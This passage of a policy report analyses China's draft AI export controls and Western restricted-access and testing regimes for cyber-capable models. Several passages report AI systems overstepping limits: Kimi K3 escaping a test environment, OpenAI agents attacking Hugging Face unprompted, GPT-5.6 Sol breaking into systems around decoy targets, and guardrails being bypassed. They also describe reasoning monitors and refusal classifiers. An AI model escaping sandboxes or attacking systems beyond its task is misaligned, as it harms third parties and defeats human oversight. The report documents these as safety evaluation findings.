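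| High-performance agents used in those same sensitive systems | Prohibited |
| Large models offered as a service after training on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted vulnerability discovery above set benchmarks | Restricted |
| Large models offered as a service after training on "important data" | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models above a compute, size or ranking threshold | Restricted |
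| Agents that plan tasks, use tools or work together, above set benchmarks | Restricted |

Only the first entry bans attack tools. The ban on agents seems to have a different purpose, since an agent that runs a Chinese ministry's network could reveal how the network works.

Vulnerability discovery gets the lighter treatment because, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out, it serves both defence and attack. 360 would need a licence to sell its Tulongfeng system to a foreign bank if the system met the benchmarks. But MOFCOM says products made with the listed technologies are not themselves controlled, and a bug report is presumably closer to a product than to the technology that found it. If so, a team in Beijing could still tell Apache about a flaw without a licence.

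General coding models are hard to classify because the same model can find a flaw, write an exploit and repair the code. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, whether a technology is designed mainly for use against sensitive systems may affect its category, which should keep most general models out of the ban. But a developer whose model is unusually good at writing malware would want written confirmation of this, because a licence is available for a restricted model but not for a prohibited one.

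### How the conditions on large models combine

Press summaries differ on which large models the draft covers. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a restriction on models that either rank in the world's top ten or have at least 2 trillion parameters and were trained on important data. On that reading, a huge model trained only on public web pages would not be covered unless it ranked in the top ten.

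The lawyers who worked from the annex read it differently. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on important data as an entry of its own, which can apply to a model of any size. A separate entry covers the core technology of large models, and a model falls under it by meeting any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer;
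- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain abilities.

Akin and ChinaTalk read the conditions the same way, and their reading is the one to follow. Under that reading, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would be enough, regardless of what Moonshot had trained it on.

China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The draft has two exceptions for models trained on such data. The first applies if the data is lawfully available to the public. The second applies if the data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and doesn't substantially improve research in the field concerned, the developer takes security measures, and the model doesn't reproduce the data in its answers. Neither exception applies to the entry on core technology,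 so a model with 3 trillion parameters and a trace of important data could qualify for the second exception and still need a licence because of its size.

In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), researcher Zhao Qiuyan gives another misleading summary, saying that "core large models" are prohibited and "important large models" restricted. In the draft, "core" and "important" describe the training data, so MOFCOM is not proposing to ban the export of China's best models.

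### What counts as an export

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, even if its owner stays the same. A company that copies a restricted model to its own data centre in Singapore has exported it, though nobody else has received a copy.

The table shows how the ministry proposes to treat a restricted model once the new catalogue is in force.

| What the developer does | Treatment |
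|---|---|
| Delivers the weights to a foreign customer | Export; needs a licence |
| Installs the model on a customer's servers abroad | Export; needs a licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export; may get an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Export; may get an automatic licence |
| Offers access through an interface, app or website | Outside the controls |
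| Puts a lightweight version on phones or computers | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

Public technology is exempt, but open release is among the exports that get a simplified licence. This is probably because publishing the weights for the first time sends them abroad, so the developer needs a licence for that step, after which anybody can copy them freely. MOFCOM's spokesperson says the automatic licence should allow export almost as soon as a company files.

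"Core technology" also covers more than weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal list key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for faster training and inference. Most Chinese developers keep their training code private even when they publish weights, so they will still have much to control after an open release.

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that chip fabrication abroad, work on international standards and joint research using foreign resources could also qualify for simplified treatment.

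### An open model and a hosted model

Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold, but Moonshot published its weights in July, so the draft would not restrict them. If Moonshot now built an open successor with 3 trillion parameters, it would have to apply for a licence under the final catalogue. It would probably receive the licence automatically and could then upload the weights, which a hosting company in Virginia could copy without Beijing's permission. If Moonshot privately retrained the model for a bank in Dubai and delivered those weights, it would probably need another licence, because that version had never been public.

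Suppose Alibaba offers a model of the same size only as a service. It needs no export licence to let customers in Jakarta use the model through an interface. If Alibaba moves a copy to its own servers in Singapore to make the service faster, it needs a licence, but probably an automatic one. If a German manufacturer wants to run the model on its own machines, Alibaba needs an ordinary licence and may not get it.

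Running the model on an American company's cloud falls in between. The spokesperson offered automatic licences for a developer's own cloud "and similar" cases of manageable risk. Z.ai already sells through Amazon Web Services, so it will want to know whether using Amazon's servers qualifies for an automatic licence.

MOFCOM's draft makes the route with less control the easier one, which is awkward if the aim is to keep dangerous tools from criminals. The German manufacturer, whose identity Alibaba can check, faces the slowest procedure, while a ransomware gang can download Moonshot's model from a public website after an automatic licence.

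The automatic licence could still be useful because officials would learn about an open release before the upload, which China's rules for public AI services don't ensure. They might then delay a model that worried them. The final rules would determine how much discretion they have, though licensing would not really be automatic if officials could withhold a licence for any reason.

### Registration since 16 October

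One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies. etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), which follows the announcement closely, lists the transactions that require registration: transferring ownership abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and passing ownership or actual control of it to a foreign entity. MOFCOM can add others. Exporters must also register any deal they had begun but not finished by 16 October.

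They have to state who will receive the technology, in which country and for what use, and estimate the value. ChinaTalk adds that the form includes a secrecy grade. The publication found no earlier revision of the catalogue that imposed such a reporting duty, and thinks Beijing wants better data before deciding what to license.

Announcement 48 requires exporters to register, not to obtain a licence, and companies judge for themselves whether the requirement applies to them. It covers even the technologies that MOFCOM plans to prohibit, so for now the announcement requires an exporter of malware-writing AI only to register. Other laws, such as the 2021 ban on releasing attack tools, might well stop the export.

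ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign control to Meta's cancelled purchase of Manus, which had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese state could treat a similar sale in future as a technology export.

It was less obvious that publishing weights required registration, since an upload has no buyer or price. ChinaTalk noticed that the form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. That reading soon gained support. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an online account of the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

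The report is good evidence that registration did not halt open releases, although six days is quick and the state broadcaster had an obvious interest in reassuring the industry. The draft also appears to apply widely. According to ChinaTalk, no DeepSeek model then had 2 trillion parameters and no Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, so DeepSeek must have registered under the ranking test or some other entry, or simply to be safe.

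### After the consultation

The public had until 15 November to comment. Two days later Bloomberg still described the controls as a draft. MOFCOM does not appear to have issued a final catalogue since, so the registration duty continues.

If the AI entries move at the pace of earlier revisions, they would become final between about April and October 2027. MOFCOM published one draft at the end of 2022 and the final version about a year later, on 21 December 2023. Another draft, from January 2025, covered battery technology and the extraction of gallium, a metal used in chips. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports its completion that July.

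Companies also have some reason to hope for changes. In *因时而变* (2024), lawyers at Han Kun describe how the ministry cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 in the 2023 revision and narrowed several of the new entries on advanced technology after hearing from industry. This was good for AI companies selling abroad. But that revision loosened controls overall, while the current draft adds 40 entries.

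### Hy4, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen

Some developers acted before the text was final. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, according to Ding and Anderson at Bloomberg. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Over the same period, both companies' models got better at defensive work. Alibaba instead launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, so that customers can't download or alter the full version.

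Ding and Anderson present these decisions as following the government's proposal. They have the order of events right, but it doesn't show that the proposal caused the decisions. Hy4 came out less than three weeks after Announcement 48, which was long enough to add refusals or retrain the model lightly, but too short to build a new one from cleaned data. If Tencent removed material on hacking before the main training run, it must have decided to do so before the announcement.

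The July talks could plausibly have influenced developers before MOFCOM published anything, since a company that knew the ministry was considering limits on public release could start preparing months ahead. But Reuters did not name Tencent or Moonshot, and neither company has said publicly that officials asked it to weaken a model.

Moonshot also had its own reasons. In a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 broke out of its testing environment, which is poor publicity for a company seeking business customers. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Every Chinese developer could see that such a report might hurt its sales. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, may simply have been sincere when he said in November that models' cyber abilities would reach a level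 "where it's actually possible to do harm".

Even so, the draft gave Tencent and Moonshot a strong legal reason to reduce offensive ability. MOFCOM proposes a complete ban on exporting malware-writing AI, but outsiders can't yet tell which models it would cover. A developer that removes most of a model's offensive ability would stay well clear of the ban and could keep selling or publishing the model. How well the removal works once users can retrain the model is a separate question.

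The draft rule explains Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights less well. MOFCOM offers automatic licences for open releases and exempts weights that are already public. As ChinaTalk points out, this gives companies a reason to rush to release large open models before the rule becomes final.

Money is the simpler explanation for Alibaba's decision. Open weights let rival cloud companies sell a model without paying for its training, and Alibaba has its own cloud business. In September it announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which will be very expensive to train. A service available only from Alibaba is easier to charge for, and it also falls outside the proposed controls. The draft may have strengthened the case for the decision, but Alibaba already had good commercial reasons to make it.

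Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 also shows that a developer could change its release plans over cyber concerns two months before Announcement 48. The draft most likely sped up a change already under way at Tencent and Moonshot, and mattered less at Alibaba. Internal records of when each company settled its plans could prove this wrong.

### Vague thresholds and strategic assets

The ranking test is the weakest part of the drafting. According to ChinaTalk, a model can qualify through public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, global use, safety, training efficiency "or others". A developer could therefore come under control because its model was among the ten safest in the world. MOFCOM names no ranking body, and the existing ones often disagree. Akin notes that the test applies at the time of export, so a model could be ninth when a customer signs the contract and eleventh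 when the developer delivers the weights.

The numerical thresholds are clear, but they don't measure how dangerous a model is. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. Developers can also keep a model just below the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 is skilled at hacking but has only 753 billion. It would need a licence as a large model only if some ranking placed it in the top ten, though the entry on vulnerability discovery might also cover it.

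These thresholds do not match the danger, which supports the suspicion that Beijing is guarding a strategic asset. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, which tracks hacking in Asia, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as a strategic asset. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the list went beyond "routine maintenance" because it concentrated on industries where China has a growing edge.

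The rest of the list supports his view. It includes the design of advanced AI and memory chips, the technology for linking more than 10,000 AI processors, and several solar processes. Beijing has used the catalogue as a bargaining tool before. In 2020 it added algorithms to the list after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

Some Chinese supporters of the draft make the economic argument openly. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue would stop others from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology. The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for joint work on skills, technology and rules. That makes sense as diplomacy, but membership is not evidence that a buyer will keep a hacking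 tool safe.

MOFCOM's two aims are compatible, and Chinese leaders don't separate them as sharply as foreign critics do. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". The ban on malware-writing AI is easiest to explain as a way to prevent harm. The licence for models with 2 trillion parameters looks more like protection of valuable technology, since many smaller models can find flaws and a large one may be bad at it.

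### The risk to global adoption

The controls could also damage the industry they are meant to protect. Chinese developers won users abroad by letting them download, inspect and alter models. Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies using DeepSeek and Alibaba models now face uncertainty about future releases and commercial use.

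MOFCOM has a good answer for models that are already public, because the draft would not remove access to them. Its answer for future models depends on the automatic licence. If officials approve open releases within hours, most foreign users will hardly notice the rule. But a software company in Bangalore has to decide which models to build on before it knows whether approvals will be that fast.

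Private contracts are more exposed. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) advises companies to work out which rights a Chinese partner could lawfully deliver, and when. A hospital group that wants a customised model on its own servers may find it simpler to use an American or European supplier, even at a higher price. Or it might pay a local firm to adapt an older Chinese model whose weights are already public, which would earn the Chinese developer nothing.

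## The Western approach: restricted access and government testing

A hospital group that picks an American model over a Chinese one will face different restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models on their own servers and choose which customers may use the strongest cyber functions, though no law made them do so. The American and British governments test such models by agreement with the developers, while the European Union can compel a developer to cooperate.

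### The case for holding a model back

Anthropic argues for restricted access mainly because it gives defenders time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards. Until then, the makers of important software can search their code with a tool that most attackers lack. Even a few months help, because checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need this ability, and it does not propose to keep it scarce permanently.

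Anthropic also argued that it couldn't yet release such a model safely. Safeguards have to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. On 2 June the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built such safeguards.

One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a Mythos-level model. SecurityBrief Asia's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes some prompts to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which is presumably the "fallback" in Z.ai's comparison table.

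The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have settled for a filter that blocks a lot of legitimate work, which is easier to build than a precise one. Either way, the public had a version of the model within about two months of the Mythos Preview announcement, so defenders had only a short head start.

### Who gets into Project Glasswing

Glasswing began in April with roughly 50 partners. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimates that for most of them an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements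 before getting access.

Partners use the model to scan their own code, write patches and simulate attacks on their systems. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148. Mozilla's result is easier to trust because Firefox's code and patches are public.

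Security professionals outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some restrictions for approved work. Business customers can buy Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on the public models. Anthropic kept the division between public and restricted versions when it upgraded its models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 was released to the public on 1 September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

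Anthropic sets all these terms itself. A water company that it turns away has no regulator to appeal to.

### OpenAI's Critical designation

OpenAI ties access to its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules on dangerous abilities. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them;
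- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such abilities in its coming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the first at this level.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI then built a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. On this set, Astra ran arbitrary code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. In a separate test by experts, Astra built a full attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer when a single HTML file was opened.

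OpenAI considered the risks that a malicious user might direct such a model to cause harm and that the model might attack something on its own initiative, as the company's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. To counter malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often. It refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still get past these refusals, OpenAI also uses classifiers to screen traffic and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

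OpenAI guards against unauthorised action by monitoring the model's reasoning, and it can stop a task midway. It also built decoy targets from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the decoys after learning exactly what had gone wrong in July, so a model could pass these tests and still cause a different kind of accident.

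OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get Astra with tighter limits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI admits that this is more friction than it wants in the long run. Hugging Face's investigators had run into the same problem with American models in July.

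OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's framework is still better than DeepSeek's in one respect, because its Critical level depends on what a model can do rather than on what competitors have already published.

### Tests by CAISI and the AI Security Institute

Governments provide some of the outside scrutiny. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. It can test models before and after release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

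SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) says that every major American laboratory now takes part, though its list omits Meta. The article explains that participation is voluntary and that CAISI has no power to stop a release after a bad result, so the "subject to" in its title suggests more compulsion than there is.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June created another voluntary arrangement, under which developers work with the government before deploying the most capable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes an early case. On 26 June an American developer said it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The developer was free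 to refuse, but Commerce had forced Anthropic's newest models offline two weeks earlier, which must have increased the pressure to agree.

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the technology ministry, depends on similar cooperation to test unreleased models. In its tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step simulated cyberattacks. To test an open model such as Kimi K3, the institute needs only to download the weights. Open release therefore makes independent testing easier, but the testing comes too late to prevent the release. The institute has no legal power to make a developer change a model or hold it back.

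### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received an order from Commerce that went further than testing. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered its own foreign employees and that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail.

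Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to public reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told officials that researchers could get past the models' guardrails and reach the unrestricted cyber functions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too.

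The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, by which Commerce privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies dealing with particular customers in China. This one cited two legal grounds:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security;
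- a section of the export regulations that lets Commerce require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation is a poor fit for an order that applied equally to a nurse in Toronto and an intelligence officer in Moscow. A harder question for Commerce is whether using a model exports anything. The rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country, but only if the act "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who sends a prompt and receives an answer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests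 that some legislators think it lacks that authority now.

Commerce's best answer is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, giving access to the model resembles transferring it. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules on exports to foreigners inside the country exclude finished programs. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier than reconstruction, but Commerce still has a good deal to prove.

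Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

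Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce. The settlement did not establish whether Commerce had the power it claimed, so other developers have to assume that Commerce might use it again. Defensemirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agrees the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law.

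The June order in effect cut off worldwide access to a hosted model in one evening. Washington could not have done the same to an open model such as GLM-5.2, a rival that Z.ai released the week after the order, as Axios reported. American export rules generally exempt software that its maker has already published. China's draft in Announcement 48 does not restrict hosted access, whereas the June order treated such access as an export.

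### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act gives officials the clearest powers over models of this kind. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though the developer can contest the presumption.

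Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by simulated attack, and to assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are legally binding, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to show compliance.

The Commission can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an interface or to the source code. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk under Article 93. It can also use that article to make a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

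These powers extend to Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the European threshold but well below the one in China's draft export controls. The Act exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk. Z.ai or Moonshot could therefore have to show the Commission test results that they have never published in China.

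The Act doesn't require approval before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may then launch. The Commission could have a dangerous open model removed from the European market, but that wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. Enforcement against a company with no European offices or revenue would also be slow. The EU can make developers disclose more information than the other governments can, but its power to stop a release works best on hosted models.

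### Glasswing's figures and Z.ai's ledger

Anthropic publishes more about its findings than any of these laws requires. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 97 of them, or 6%. By 2 November the patched share had doubled to 12%. Anthropic breaks the November total down by stage, which shows how much the headline figure depends on the stage counted.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
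|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after such a review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the same independent check | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Z.ai says experts had already screened the 2,436 findings on its ledger, so that total is more comparable to Anthropic's 6,009 confirmed findings than to its 37,966 candidates. The table has no counterpart to the 53 findings that were public in mid-August, because it counts private reports to maintainers rather than published flaws. Z.ai's ledger was also only four days old in mid-August, while Glasswing had been running for almost seven months by November.

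Anthropic's two kinds of report total 5,087, but not all of them describe real flaws. Almost two-thirds went out without independent review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 published ones, confirmed six as low in severity and not yet assessed the other nine. About three-quarters of the assessed reports were therefore wrong. The rate may be better elsewhere, because few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl.

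Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real covers only the sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed. VulnCheck asks how the rate could rise while Anthropic was marking more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The rate is therefore a fair measure of whether the flaws the model reports exist, but a poor measure of how many new ones it has found.

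VulnCheck also makes the record look worse than it is. It counts 217 fixes, about a third of Anthropic's figure, because it includes only the entries marked as fixed in the public ledger. The ledger probably lists many patched flaws only as disclosed until their details can be published. VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. It sees this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but attacks would also be rare if defenders had found the flaws first.

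Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, complained about the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it odd that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The ledger partly addresses his objection. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the full report. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. Outsiders still can't judge a finding until the report is out.

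Anthropic and its reviewers have not passed some of the flaws on to anyone else. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reached maintainers by that route. Duplicates and bugs that others had already reported explain part of the gap, but Anthropic admits that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because it hasn't had the capacity to report them. Maintainers may therefore not know about some of the flaws Anthropic holds, as with those under Z.ai's embargo. Neither ledger shows whether a government has seen a flaw.

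Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic has generally given maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. For reports from 1 January 2027, it will aim for 30 days if the flaw is critical or high in severity and 45 days otherwise, with a possible 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers' models will soon find the same flaws, but they are risky while maintainers have patched only one report in eight.

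Anthropic has also moved some of the checking to maintainers. In October it launched a scanner that lets them request a scan and sort the results themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A well-staffed project may prefer this to waiting for a reviewer, but it gives a volunteer with little free time another list of results to sort, much as Z.ai's offer of free scans does.

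### Open rivals, excluded users and state ties

Niels Provos, a security engineer who used to work at Google, and Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, criticise restricting access to models without a plan for open rivals. Their criticism is strong because criminals who can't get Mythos 5 from Anthropic can still use GLM-5.3, and each new open model makes the restriction less effective. A serious plan would pay people to write and install patches during the months of delay that restriction provides. Anthropic says it wants to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. That is the right priority, but judging by the number of patches, it still has far to go.

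Restricting access has still given defenders some time. GLM-5.3 appeared four months after Mythos Preview and, by Z.ai's own figures, was weaker at building exploits. Mozilla's 271 repairs show how much a capable organisation can fix in that time. But a hospital that installs updates twice a year may not benefit from a four-month delay.

Chinese analysts complained in April that Glasswing shut out Chinese companies. Its expansion to more than 15 countries weakens the charge that the scheme is purely American, but it doesn't help a bank in Shanghai that wants early warning. The bank gets public patches for Linux or Firefox on the same day as everyone else, although Glasswing members may know weeks earlier what is coming and can prepare.

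The exclusion has a reasonable security rationale, because the 2021 vulnerability rules could require a Chinese member to pass what it learned to MIIT. But it harms hospitals and banks that had no part in writing those rules. The June order also showed foreign customers, including those in allied countries, that they could lose an American model without warning. That risk gives them a reason other than price to want a model they can download.

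The criticism of Chinese teams' state ties applies to American laboratories as well. SecurityBrief Asia describes Glasswing as a project that Anthropic runs with the US government. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under the definition this report uses for Chinese companies, these contracts are enough to make all four government-linked.

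American AI companies' ties to the government don't make them obedient. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Just Security reports speculation that this dispute led the Commerce Department to single the company out in June. No American law sets a two-day deadline like China's for reporting flaws to the government, though American agencies have a procedure for deciding whether to disclose flaws they know about. A foreign maintainer who distrusts Z.ai's promises because of the Chinese government may reasonably ask Anthropic the same questions. The answers differ mainly because Chinese providers must report flaws by law, while American companies cooperate mostly by contract or choice.

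### The US-China channel and the four systems

After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. The United States called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement a day later called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

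The channel could be useful if an agent escaped from a test in California and attacked a hospital in Wuhan, because Chinese officials would need to know quickly that it was an accident. The channel is less suited to preventing such an accident. Neither country has given the other a say in the testing or release of its models, so those decisions remain with the companies and authorities described below.

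| | China | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers and research institutes, mostly by choice; the CAC requires assessments for some public services | Developers; CAISI by voluntary agreement | Developers; the AI Security Institute, by agreement for unreleased models | Developers must test models with systemic risk; the Commission can run its own evaluations |
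| Who can block | The CAC for public services; MOFCOM for some exports if its draft becomes final; officials by informal pressure | Commerce claimed the power through export licences, on disputed legal grounds | No authority with a power specific to AI models | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall, but doesn't approve models before release |
| Who gets early access | Partners that the developer picks, as with GLM-5.3 | Glasswing members and OpenAI's testers; CAISI for testing | The AI Security Institute for testing; others through company schemes | No public scheme; some organisations may qualify for company schemes |
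| What is public | Some model cards and Z.ai's ledger; few safety results | Company reports and Anthropic's ledger; some government findings | Selected test results | The legal duties and a list of models with systemic risk; most company filings stay confidential |

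## Do state hackers get flaws before they are fixed?

No published record traces a flaw from a Chinese company's report to an intelligence officer and then to an attack, so critics of the 2021 vulnerability rules argue from timing. If Chinese hackers keep exploiting flaws shortly before fixes come out, they may be getting advance information, and the state databases are an obvious possible source. Defenders of the Chinese teams can answer that good hackers find flaws themselves, buy them or work them out from a patch.

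To show that the reporting system arms hackers, critics would need evidence of opportunity, access and use for the same flaw. A state body has an opportunity if the details could reach it from people who know about the flaw. It has access if the details do reach it before the fix. Use means that state hackers exploit the flaw before the fix.

### Late entries in CNNVD

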